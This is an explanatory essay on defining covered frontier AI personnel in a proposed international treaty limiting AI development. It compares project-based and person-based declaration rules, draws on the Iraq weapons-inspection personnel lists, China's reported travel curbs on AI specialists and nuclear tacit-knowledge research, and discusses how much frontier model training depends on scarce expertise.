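# Who should be listed as frontier AI personnel under an international agreement

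## What would a treaty list of AI personnel be for?

Frontier AI personnel are the people who build, or could build, the most capable AI models. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how capable states and companies may make these models. A state that signed one would want evidence that the others were complying. Most of the evidence under discussion concerns computer chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of firms. Other evidence would come from inspectors interviewing AI researchers or tracking where they work.

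Someone has to decide whom inspectors may call. Covered personnel are the people an agreement would require a state to declare. The state would send a personnel declaration, which may be a list of names or only a count by category, to a verifying body (the inspectors or other states that check it). No agreement of this kind is in force, and the proposals are vague about who should be covered.

### How developers make a frontier model

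A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers, divides the work into stages. First, developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. In pretraining, the model works through this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and picks up most of its general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs less computation than pretraining but a lot of human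 labour. Developers then build the model into a product, release it and keep correcting it. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most companies keep the details to themselves, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Pretraining uses most of the computation, and a mistake there would waste a lot of it, so the team made the important choices beforehand using small experiments. It fitted a rule for how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, should change as models grow. It chose the mix of web text, code and mathematics by predicting how each mix would score at full scale. In a shorter middle stage, it trained the model to handle much longer documents, using 1.9 trillion tokens that were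 chosen more carefully. For post-training, the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, and merged them into a single model. Post-training took 13.3 days, of which the merging took only minutes. The team ran evaluations throughout and used the results to decide what data to use.

The contributor lists in such reports are the closest thing to a public roster of the people who do this work. *K2-Horizon* lists 13 core contributors under pretraining machine learning and infrastructure (the software and computing cluster that keep a long run going) and 30 under post-training data. Other headings cover evaluation, inference and project management, and many names appear under more than one. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on a South Korean model, divides 43 people into model engineering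 (18), data engineering (20), computing infrastructure (2), and business and compliance (3). *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses just two headings, one for research and engineering and one for business and compliance.

A treaty drafter could not borrow these categories unchanged, because a person listed under "infrastructure" in one organisation would be listed under "research and engineering" in another. The lists also go out of date quickly. Xu and colleagues put an asterisk beside everyone who had already left the team, and Baek and colleagues marked five people whose affiliation had changed since they did the work.

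### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal to involve AI researchers directly comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation) and monitors those above 10²². Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per token for each parameter in use), so the ban would cover a model that a university built in 2026.

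A limit on computation alone would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. Their Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of slipping under the computation limits;
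- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. A technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited" work. Controlled work may continue under monitoring, but states must prevent prohibited work and may not fund, teach or publish it. The body can move the boundaries later.

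Article IX covers checks on compliance. Each state would make a domestic agency responsible for knowing the researchers and organisations near the restricted areas of research, telling them the rules and punishing violations. For international checks, Scher and colleagues offer three mechanisms that the technical body could adopt or add to.

The first mechanism is interviews, in which American and Chinese officials would question researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The researcher's own government could observe the interview to prevent misconduct. The second is monitoring the same people's employment status. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. The third is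 auditing, in which the United States and China would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies.

A version of the treaty text on the website of a 2025 book that argues for such a ban has inspectors monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 draft includes only employment status. Payroll and tax records can show where a person works, and a researcher might tolerate that kind of check. Monitoring whereabouts means following someone's movements, but it would also catch cases that employment records miss, such as a professor employed by a university who spends half the year at a military site.

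Neither version defines whom these provisions cover. Article II of the draft defines twenty terms, some very exactly. For example, a chip cluster falls under the treaty if its capacity exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the definition includes a network speed. But Article II does not define "researcher". The draft also sets no test of role or seniority, and the figures in its commentary range from hundreds of people to tens of millions, depending on who is counted.

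The gap makes the status of chip engineers, at least, ambiguous. Chip design is restricted research under Article VIII, so on a literal reading of Article IX, every engineer who has worked on AI chips could be interviewed. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues treat monitoring these engineers as optional, for states willing to pay for it, and suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper.

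All of this is a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents it as an example that states would approach, if at all, through smaller steps such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The interviews are among the easier parts to set up. The catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews on neutral ground, with privacy and safety guarantees, as highly feasible in under a year.

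### Who might break the rules

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper, comes closest to defining covered personnel. It calls organisations and individuals "high-risk" if they are relatively likely to carry out restricted research that makes a difference. They might qualify because their permitted work resembles restricted research, or because they have the expertise and resources to do it. The paper gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of organisations, but it gives no example of an individual and, again, no test by job or rank.

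Scher nevertheless attaches consequences to the label. High-risk organisations and individuals would probably have to declare themselves to the verifying body and accept monitoring. The paper's 28 mechanisms include software that watches researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and review of papers before publication. Scher thinks some of these might look undesirable on closer inspection. Still, someone with the label could lose a good deal of ordinary freedom at work, so the missing definition matters.

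Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project to build superintelligence, on the model of the Manhattan Project, with hidden data centres and excellent security. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that is known to the verifying body and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small, poorly funded group, perhaps with ideological motives, that would make progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if at all.

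Chip controls work better for some of these three than for others. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Proving that an idea works at full scale takes far more hardware, so it is easier to detect, but the early research could happen almost anywhere, which is much of the reason to monitor people.

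### Know-how and witnesses

A treaty list of AI personnel can serve two different purposes. The know-how purpose is to identify people whose skills a forbidden project would need. The witness purpose is to identify people who would be likely to notice such a project.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the witness purpose. It argues that checks on personnel work because it is hard for a large group to collude without anyone revealing the secret. A whistleblower reveals a violation deliberately, while an interviewee may reveal one by accident, because colleagues who have agreed to lie must all tell the same story convincingly. Neither needs exceptional technical skill, and the paper warns that the published contributor lists of AI models probably leave out many people who could report a violation, including those who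 build and maintain data centres and those who work for suppliers.

A technician who replaces failed parts in a data centre could not train a frontier model and would be no use to a secret project as a researcher. But the technician would see if new servers were filling a hall that was supposed to be out of use. By contrast, an engineer who led pretraining at a large company and left last year to teach no longer sees what happens inside the company, but might be the first person a secret project tried to hire.

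A list for the know-how purpose would include the engineer and leave out the technician. It would need names, since a count cannot show that a particular expert has gone missing, and it would have to follow people from job to job. A list for the witness purpose would cover everyone who can observe a given place or project, including junior staff. It could drop people some time after they leave, when they have nothing recent to report. It would also have to be complete enough for the verifying body to choose its own interviewees, because the declaring state would send loyal ones if it could choose.

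The two lists also work against different violators. A secret state project will not declare its staff, so inspectors have no list of witnesses to call. But they can notice when several people with rare skills have left their known jobs and cannot give a good account of their new ones. Monitoring employment makes most sense for finding such projects, and it requires a know-how list. Everyone already knows that an established company employs experts, so there inspectors want to learn what those experts are doing. A mechanism in Scher fits this case well, with five or more employees from different divisions each attesting that no restricted research is under way. Drawing them from different divisions selects them for what they can see.

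Neither list helps much against a rogue academic or a group of three, because there are hardly any witnesses and the members may never have held the kind of job that would put them on a know-how list. A state could try to keep its own secret project similarly small. Baker and colleagues name this as a weakness of the whole approach, since a violator may involve only a few people whom it has vetted and keeps under surveillance.

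Automation would weaken the case for listing people for their know-how more than the case for listing them as witnesses. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, possibly all of it, and notes that a violator would then need computing power but no human experts. Listing people for their know-how would then serve no purpose. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of witnesses, but they point out that an organisation's leaders, the people who oversee the systems in use, and the staff who build and maintain the data centres may remain even if AI engineers become fully replaceable.

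The draft agreement does not separate the two purposes. Its interview provision selects people by research background, which tests for know-how, and Scher describes the main aim of such interviews as finding out whether the researchers themselves have broken the rules. Scher would also interview officials as witnesses who might know of a secret project, but there is no rule for finding other people who might know. Inspectors working from Article IX's categories would have no reason to interview the technician, though the technician could still come forward under the draft's separate whistleblower article, which covers many people who are not researchers.

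## Should coverage follow the project or the person?

A treaty could list everyone who works, or has worked, on a defined project, such as a large training run, or it could list people for their knowledge or skill, wherever they now work. The choice depends on what the list is for, because a project-based list would mostly identify witnesses, while a person-based list would mostly identify people with know-how. The MIRI draft is not limited to either approach, since its interviews cover both past and adjacent work.

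### A clause for each rule

A drafter who wanted project-based coverage might write something like this:

> Each Party shall declare every person who works for more than 30 days on a training run above 10²² FLOP, or on the experiments, data and software that prepare for it. The organisation responsible for the run shall keep the records and report changes within 30 days. A person comes off the declaration when their work on the run ends.

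The threshold is the level above which the MIRI draft would monitor training runs, and the 30-day periods are placeholders. A person goes on the list when they start work on a run that the state has to declare anyway, so nobody has to judge how good they are. The developer keeps the records and already has most of them in its payroll, building passes, computing cluster accounts and log of who changed which code. Inspectors can check the declaration against those records. The declaration is wrong if, for example, it omits someone who has been submitting jobs to the cluster for two months.

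The clause covers preparation because one limited to the main run could miss the people who did the small experiments beforehand. But this wording could lead to disputes about where a project ends, because researchers at a large developer share code and ideas across many projects. A company that wanted to keep someone off the list could assign them to general research and let colleagues use the results in the covered project.

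The clause has two larger gaps. If nobody declares a project, there is no list of its staff, and anyone who leaves a declared project is no longer tracked. A ban makes the second gap much worse. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving only small projects to declare. When the treaty took effect, the people who had built the world's most capable models would not be on any declared project unless they had joined one of the small ones.

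A person-based clause might read:

> Each Party shall declare every person living in its territory who could make a substantial contribution to a frontier-scale training run, whether or not they now do such work. A national authority shall assess candidates, keep the records and note each person's current employer. The authority shall review each declared person every two years and remove those it finds could no longer make such a contribution.

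If coverage follows the person, people are listed because an official has assessed them. The authority first has to find candidates, by asking developers and universities or by reading papers, and then decide what "could" and "substantial" mean for each one. (How to measure expertise is a separate problem.) The state has to keep the records, because an employer usually doesn't know what its former staff are doing. It is also hard to decide when to remove someone, because skills fade slowly and have no clear end date as a job does, so a cautious authority will keep renewing everyone's listing.

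Two honest authorities could assess the same 500 engineers and produce different lists. A dishonest one could leave out the ten people it needed for a secret project and, if challenged, call the omission a difference of opinion. Hiding people this way is harder under the project clause, where an omission is a false statement about who worked on a run, and an access log can expose it. Even when both authorities are honest, a specialist who emigrates could go unlisted, because the old authority removes the name and the new one may not have heard of the person. The clause would also have to require one state to notify the other.

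### Three people

The difference shows up most clearly in individual cases.

| Person | Project-based clause | Person-based clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pretraining lead who resigned last month | Comes off the list on leaving | Stays on the list |
| A new graduate on a declared run | Goes on the list after 30 days | Probably doesn't qualify |
| An expert who moves from a declared run to an undeclared project | Comes off on leaving, and the new project declares nobody | Stays on the list, with a stated employer that inspectors can check |

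Under the project clause, the lead and the expert look the same to inspectors, because each was named in one month's declaration and missing from the next. The lead may be teaching undergraduates while the expert is training an illegal model, but people often leave AI companies, so inspectors have no reason to ask about either.

The person-based clause gives inspectors a reason to ask about an expert's move only if the authority had already listed that expert. A state planning a secret project would prefer never to list its recruits, or would give them cover jobs. So the list has to exist before the violation starts, and inspectors need a way to check whether a stated job is real.

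The person-based clause would wrongly leave out the graduate, because a secret project would have little use for someone in their first months of work. But the graduate sits in the meetings, reads the training logs and would probably notice if the run went well past its declared size. Graduates also learn quickly. After two years on frontier runs, this one might be someone a secret project would want. The authority might not find out until its next review, whereas project records would have shown the graduate's whole career.

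### Iraq's list of weapons personnel

The closest precedent for project-based coverage comes from weapons inspections. In November 2002, UN Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq a last opportunity to prove that it had disarmed (United Nations, 2002). The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected for nuclear weapons.

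In the copy of the resolution on the University of Texas' *The Politics of Oil* page, paragraph 7 gave both bodies the right to a list of everyone "currently and formerly associated with" the country's programmes for ballistic missiles and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or with the sites where it researched, developed and produced them. The clause does not mention skill or rank, so read literally it covers a cleaner at a missile factory.

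An earlier American and British draft, which the University of Cambridge has online, asked for "all personnel associated" with the programmes and did not mention time. The words "currently and formerly" mattered because Iraq maintained that it no longer had any banned weapons programmes, so it could have answered a request for current staff without naming anyone. An AI treaty that banned frontier training runs would have the same problem from its first day, and including the word "formerly" is the obvious solution.

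The resolution's clause covered everyone and did not require Iraq to list people by level of responsibility, but the inspectors asked it to do so. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002), who headed UNMOVIC, said he had suggested that Iraq proceed "in pyramid fashion", starting with the leaders of each programme and going down through management, scientists, engineers and technicians. Iraq could leave out the basic layer of workers. According to Dawn's *Iraq drafting requested list of scientists*, a spokesman for the inspectors told reporters that the list should run from the top down to scientists and engineers, which would leave out the technicians Blix had included.

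Iraq delivered its list on 28 December, with over 500 names across the four fields (IAEA, 2002). In January, Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for briefing the Security Council* that the part concerning UNMOVIC named 393 people: 117 for chemical weapons, 120 for biological weapons and 156 for missiles. Blix called this inadequate. The list left out some people whom Iraq had named in its own earlier declarations, and many whom the UN's previous inspectors, UNSCOM, had interviewed or had found mentioned in Iraqi documents.

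Later that month, Blix (2003) reported in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that Iraq had listed some 400 people, while UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 associated with the same programmes. Iraq had by then added about 80 names, which brought its list to roughly one in seven of the people UNSCOM had known of.

Blix had invited Iraq to leave out ordinary workers, and the 3,500 may include some of them, since he did not divide that figure by rank. This may explain part of the gap, but it is a weaker explanation for people Iraq had itself thought worth declaring a few years earlier.

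The inspectors could make this complaint because they had their own records from the inspections of 1991 to 1998, and because the definition depended on whether a person had worked on the programme, which was a matter of fact. If the resolution had asked for everyone capable of making nerve agents, Iraq could have defended 117 names as its honest assessment. Without UNSCOM's files, 393 names might have looked reasonable. The body verifying an AI treaty would start with no files of its own. The contributor lists in published model reports could partly substitute for them, at least for developers that publish such lists.

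The resolution also had a procedural weakness, because it gave inspectors the right to ask for names but set no deadline for Iraq to supply them. Blix told the Council that Iraq had left names out of several chapters of its 7 December declaration, saying it expected a separate request. The delay was only three weeks, but a treaty that made the list a standing duty with a deadline would avoid it.

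People were listed because of the projects they had worked on, but the inspectors meant to use the list to follow what those people did afterwards. They hoped to learn, for example, where people who had worked on biological weapons were now. Blix pointed out that this could help Iraq, because if the people on the list had moved to permitted work, that would lend some support to its claim that the programmes had stopped.

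### China's controls on AI specialists

The nearest precedent for person-based coverage is a Chinese national security measure that is not based on a treaty. Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026, citing anonymous sources, that some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law).

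China has restricted travel for years, but mostly by job. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) mentions restrictions on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms, which are known to hold their senior executives' passports. Officials reportedly add individuals to the new list based on how critical they judge each person to be to the country, not only on seniority or employer. The people they had notified so far included startup founders, researchers and executives. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the controls would affect, or which levels and roles might be added later.

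If the report is right, this is very nearly how the person-based clause would work. A government assesses individuals, and the resulting list includes people from different companies and ranks. So a state can apparently make such a list, but a second state may not be able to check it. China does not have to explain its choices to anyone, since it both writes the list and uses it. Under a treaty, American inspectors would want to know why a particular engineer was missing, and the answer "we do not consider her critical" would be almost impossible to refute.

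China reportedly drew up its list to stop technology and expertise from leaking abroad. That list would be an excellent starting point for a treaty declaration, but a rival that received it would learn which engineers to recruit. A government in that position has a reason to declare fewer people than it has identified, even if it is hiding no forbidden project.

The published law is a separate thing, and it is narrower. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed new exit and entry rules, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the authorities to stop three groups of Chinese citizens from leaving the country:

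- people who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally;
- people whose unlawful acts abroad have endangered national security and interests;
- people who have violated export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.

Only the third group has much to do with AI specialists, and it covers people for violations rather than for their projects or skills. An engineer who has sent a controlled file overseas may fall within Article 4 regardless of skill, but one who has broken no regulation does not. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the rules create no new general system of exit approval.

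CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese trade-control body, reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who might threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific law such as the export-control rules. For technology cases the wording favours Song and Guan, since it requires a violation, but the phrase "or other regulations" leaves officials a lot of discretion. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless notice could affect national security, so an outsider would often be unable to tell which reading they had applied.

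So the published rules do not confirm the list that Bloomberg described, but it could still exist, because the government could run an approval system under other powers or through informal instructions to companies.

The reported controls have since grown. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report, says that officials had recently begun explaining wider restrictions to the founders and heads of important companies. The spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips abroad. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that the government plans to lengthen the list over time.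 Two sources told Bloomberg that agencies had already told several specialists that their relatives would need clearance to travel. These claims again come from anonymous sources, and the technology provision in Article 4 covers the person who committed the violation and does not mention relatives.

An executive's twelve-year-old has no know-how and has witnessed nothing. Relatives are presumably listed because a specialist whose children are at home is more likely to come back. That may make sense for a government trying to keep people in the country, but it doesn't belong in a treaty meant to find forbidden projects. After about four months, the reported list included people who met no test of skill. A treaty would therefore need to include a skill test in its text and specify that nobody is declared because of a family connection, since "strategically important" is too loose a phrase to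 exclude relatives.

### Combining the rules

Most of the damage to the project-based clause comes from its last sentence, which drops people on the day they leave. A drafter could replace it:

> A person stays on the declaration for three years after their work on the run ends. During that time they shall tell the national authority of any change of employer.

This handles all three people in the table without anyone having to assess their talent. The graduate goes on the list after 30 days. The lead who resigned last month stays on it, and so does the expert, who would now break the rule by not naming an employer. The developer loses touch with people once they leave, so it can no longer keep the whole record and would have to pass leavers' names to a national authority. The list would also be longer. If a project has 500 staff and a fifth leave and are replaced each year, three years of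 leavers add about 300 names, or fewer if some join other declared runs.

Three years is a guess, and there is no good precedent for the right number. The Chinese exit rules set fixed periods of six months to three years for the document-fraud and conduct-abroad groups, but no term for technology violations. Those periods are also based on a person's wrongdoing, not on how long their knowledge stays useful.

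A year on the list might be enough for witnesses, but the right period for people with know-how is harder to set because it depends on how fast methods improve. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year. If that continued, someone who had learned nothing new for three years would need about 27 times as much computation (3 × 3 × 3) to match an up-to-date rival, which would suggest a short period. A treaty that restricts research would slow this progress, so the more effective it was, the longer people would need to stay on the list. If it stopped progress entirely, an engineer who left the field when the treaty began might still be close to the state of the art five years later.

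A state could also wait out any fixed period. It could give an expert a harmless job for three years and then move them into a secret laboratory. The rule would still have achieved something, because the state would have lost three years and the expert would be out of practice.

The clause would also need a starting date, for the same reason Iraq's list needed the word "formerly". A treaty might cover anyone who had worked on a run above the threshold in the three years before it took effect. Developers could compile those names from old payrolls and code histories, but they could more easily leave someone out of a historical list than a current one, because an inspector cannot count past staff in person.

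That still leaves out experts who have never worked on a declared run, such as a professor with unusual ideas or someone who trained abroad. A small amount of person-based coverage could help, and it would work better if the declaring state did not choose all the names. Each side could nominate, say, 50 people a year who were missing from the other's declaration. The state that received a nomination would have to add the person or show where they worked. The verifying body would then arrive with names of its own, much as UNMOVIC did with UNSCOM's 3,500 names. But a state can only nominate people it has heard of, and its nominations would reveal which of the other side's researchers it considered important.

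Another way to combine the rules is to sort people when they leave. Everyone on a declared run would be listed while they worked on it. Afterwards, those who had led part of the work would stay on the list for three years and everyone else for six months, so the graduate would come off it well before the pretraining lead. This brings back some judgement, but only about which job a person held, which can usually be settled from the developer's records.

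The evidence from Iraq and China suggests that coverage should follow the project, because inspectors can check whether someone worked on a project but not an opinion about that person's importance. Adding a starting date and a fixed period after leaving would cover most of the people whom a project clause alone would miss. No version of the rule would reveal a secret project that trained its own staff from the beginning and never hired anyone from a declared run. How serious that gap is depends on whether people can learn to build a frontier model without first working with others who have done it.

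## How much does frontier AI development depend on scarce human know-how?

Tracking AI experts makes sense only if a secret project would struggle without them. If a state could give a few dozen physics graduates some textbooks and a large cluster and have a frontier model a year later, inspectors would gain little from knowing where the people who built earlier models work. The best-developed argument that experience is hard to replace comes from research on nuclear weapons.

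### Tacit knowledge in bomb design

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made that argument in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Physics Today quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as anything people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by doing the work, usually beside someone who already knows how.

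MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the skill of making nuclear weapons might disappear if much of it is tacit and nobody uses it for long enough (they suggest two generations). A state that wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent it, even with all the old documents. They were replying to the usual view that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because the physics is public.

Some of their evidence comes from wartime Los Alamos. By early 1943 the basic idea of an atomic bomb was in place, and some leading physicists expected the rest to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who would run the laboratory, had guessed that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Part of the growth came from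 the unexpected discovery that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that would have set off the planned plutonium bomb too early. But many of the hardest problems were practical. The staff had to learn to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles, to make crucibles that could hold molten plutonium, and to fire every detonator at virtually the same instant.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. They said a new designer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to write a classified textbook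 of weapons design.

The spread of the atomic bomb to other countries is the most relevant evidence for a treaty. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, had to justify asking for 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number.

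Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. They could list the atomic bomb's components and explain the principle, but none knew how to make a suitable crucible for plutonium. Britain took five years to build a bomb. Its planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Some of the delay had other causes, such as a shortage of money for producing plutonium. Still, the British case suggests that twenty veterans of a project that employed thousands bring only part of its know-how.

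The same history shows that people can learn without veterans. The Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear bombs with little personal contact with anyone who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process down. On their evidence, keeping every experienced person away from a secret project would delay it but probably not prevent it.

The length of the delay is hard to estimate. Nearly every national programme had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design a weapon, so their timelines don't show how long design alone took. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is an exception, since it could use existing American material and had access to Los Alamos documents. It opened in 1952, its first two tests failed, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately chosen a new design, which may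 also have slowed it down.

The main counter-evidence concerns simple bombs. Nautilus describes a secret experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb using unclassified information. They succeeded, but only on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that outsiders have drafted roughly feasible designs, but point out that someone still has to make the parts. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the plutonium could build a crude weapon with kitchen bowls and plastic explosive. He later put his name to an analysis with the more cautious conclusion that the builders would need people with experience of casting and machining nuclear materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted that a crude, low-skill bomb would be easy to build, but they did not rule it out.

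Their interviews also have a weakness. Many weapons designers wanted nuclear testing to continue, so they had a reason to stress that computers could not replace their judgement. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

Iraq's nuclear weapons program suggests that ready-made equipment does not remove the need for know-how. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and it collected the published literature and some relevant software. It still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 partly explains this, but inspectors also found that Iraq was short of skilled people.

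### What went wrong with GPT-4.5

AI developers rarely describe their difficulties in public, but in April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded discussion of them between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the people who trained GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the recording, summarizes the discussion. The project took about two years and aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Planning and trial runs started about a year before the main run. The team launched that run with many problems unsolved, on a new generation of hardware that failed often in the early weeks.

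Much of what the team described would count as tacit knowledge. They had to judge from noisy measurements whether the run was healthy, which one of them likened to reading tea leaves. At one point they were investigating several faults that looked unrelated. All of them came from a single bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. The team had voted on the likely explanations, and the correct one got the fewest votes. Experience did not help them guess the answer, though it may have helped them keep looking until somebody found it.

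People who had trained GPT-4 could not train GPT-4.5 simply by repeating what they had done. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same technical stack it used for GPT-4. One reason was that the new run had to span several clusters.

Scher gives a more general reason why developers learn things from large training runs that they don't learn from small ones. Practitioners report that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail at larger scale, and some of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A developer has to try an idea on a very large run to find out how well it works at that scale. Such runs are rare and expensive, as nuclear tests were, so few people have worked on several.

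The comparison with weapons designers has limits. The Soviet Union still had to cast the explosives itself after stealing a diagram of a bomb, whereas a stolen training program will run, at least on similar hardware, and already contains the fixes for bugs that took its first users weeks to find. AI researchers can also test most of their ideas in small experiments within days, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test. Nobody has ten years' experience of training large language models, because the transformer, the type of neural network behind them, dates only from 2017, so some people evidently became experts much faster than a weapons designer could.

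### Five to ten people

In the same discussion, OpenAI's engineers estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Deciphr AI's notes include the quote that it took "hundreds of people almost all of OpenAI's effort to do GPT-4.5", a newer and larger model. Some reports instead say that hundreds of people built GPT-4, which would mean that the number needed for the same job fell by a factor of at least twenty in a few years. If the notes are accurate, those reports compare two different models, so the figures do not measure how much easier GPT-4 became to train.

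Know-how seems to be scarcest for work that nobody has done yet, and to stop being scarce once the solutions are in code that others can run. A few engineers could recreate an old model, while the latest one took most of the company to build. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected something similar in their own field, where the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise a skill or build it into a machine.

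The estimate also assumes that the five to ten people would be working inside OpenAI, with its code, data and computing cluster, and with colleagues nearby. Ten engineers starting from nothing in a secret laboratory would have a much harder time, unless the state had stolen the code or could build on a good public version.

A secret project that needed only a small team would be a serious problem for a list of frontier AI personnel, because it might not need anyone on the list. Scher calls the skills needed to advance the frontier rare, and puts the number of relevant researchers at thousands or tens of thousands. If 2,000 people could do the work, a figure near the low end of that range, and a declaration named 1,800 of them, 200 would be unlisted. A secret project that needed 300 people would have to take at least 100 from the list, and inspectors might notice. A project that needed eight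 could hire all of them from the 200 unlisted people.

Most of what a state would need to know to break the computation limit in the MIRI draft is already common knowledge, as the university team behind K2-Horizon showed. A list of everyone who could do the same would be long and would keep growing. A list based on know-how is easier to defend if it covers people who could take AI beyond the best existing models, because the treaty is meant to prevent that advance, and experience is hardest to replace in that work.

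### How fast the knowledge spreads

Developers have put a lot of practical knowledge online. In 2022 Meta published the logbook, including records of hardware failures and restarts, that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has published long guides, with code, to training on many chips at once. Detailed model reports such as K2-Horizon's also spare newcomers a lot of expensive trial and error.

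Documents of this kind make one team's tacit knowledge explicit for everyone else, but most of them describe models well below the frontier. They also can't cover faults that appear only on hardware nobody has used before, and such faults took up a lot of the GPT-4.5 team's time.

New companies have caught up quickly. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 and was releasing models close to the leaders' within two years. Its founders included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so its speed is consistent with the idea that experienced researchers matter. DeepSeek, which started the same year, also got close, but it recruited mainly from Chinese universities. It had published research to learn from and engineers from the investment fund that owned it, and did not need a large group of people from the American companies.

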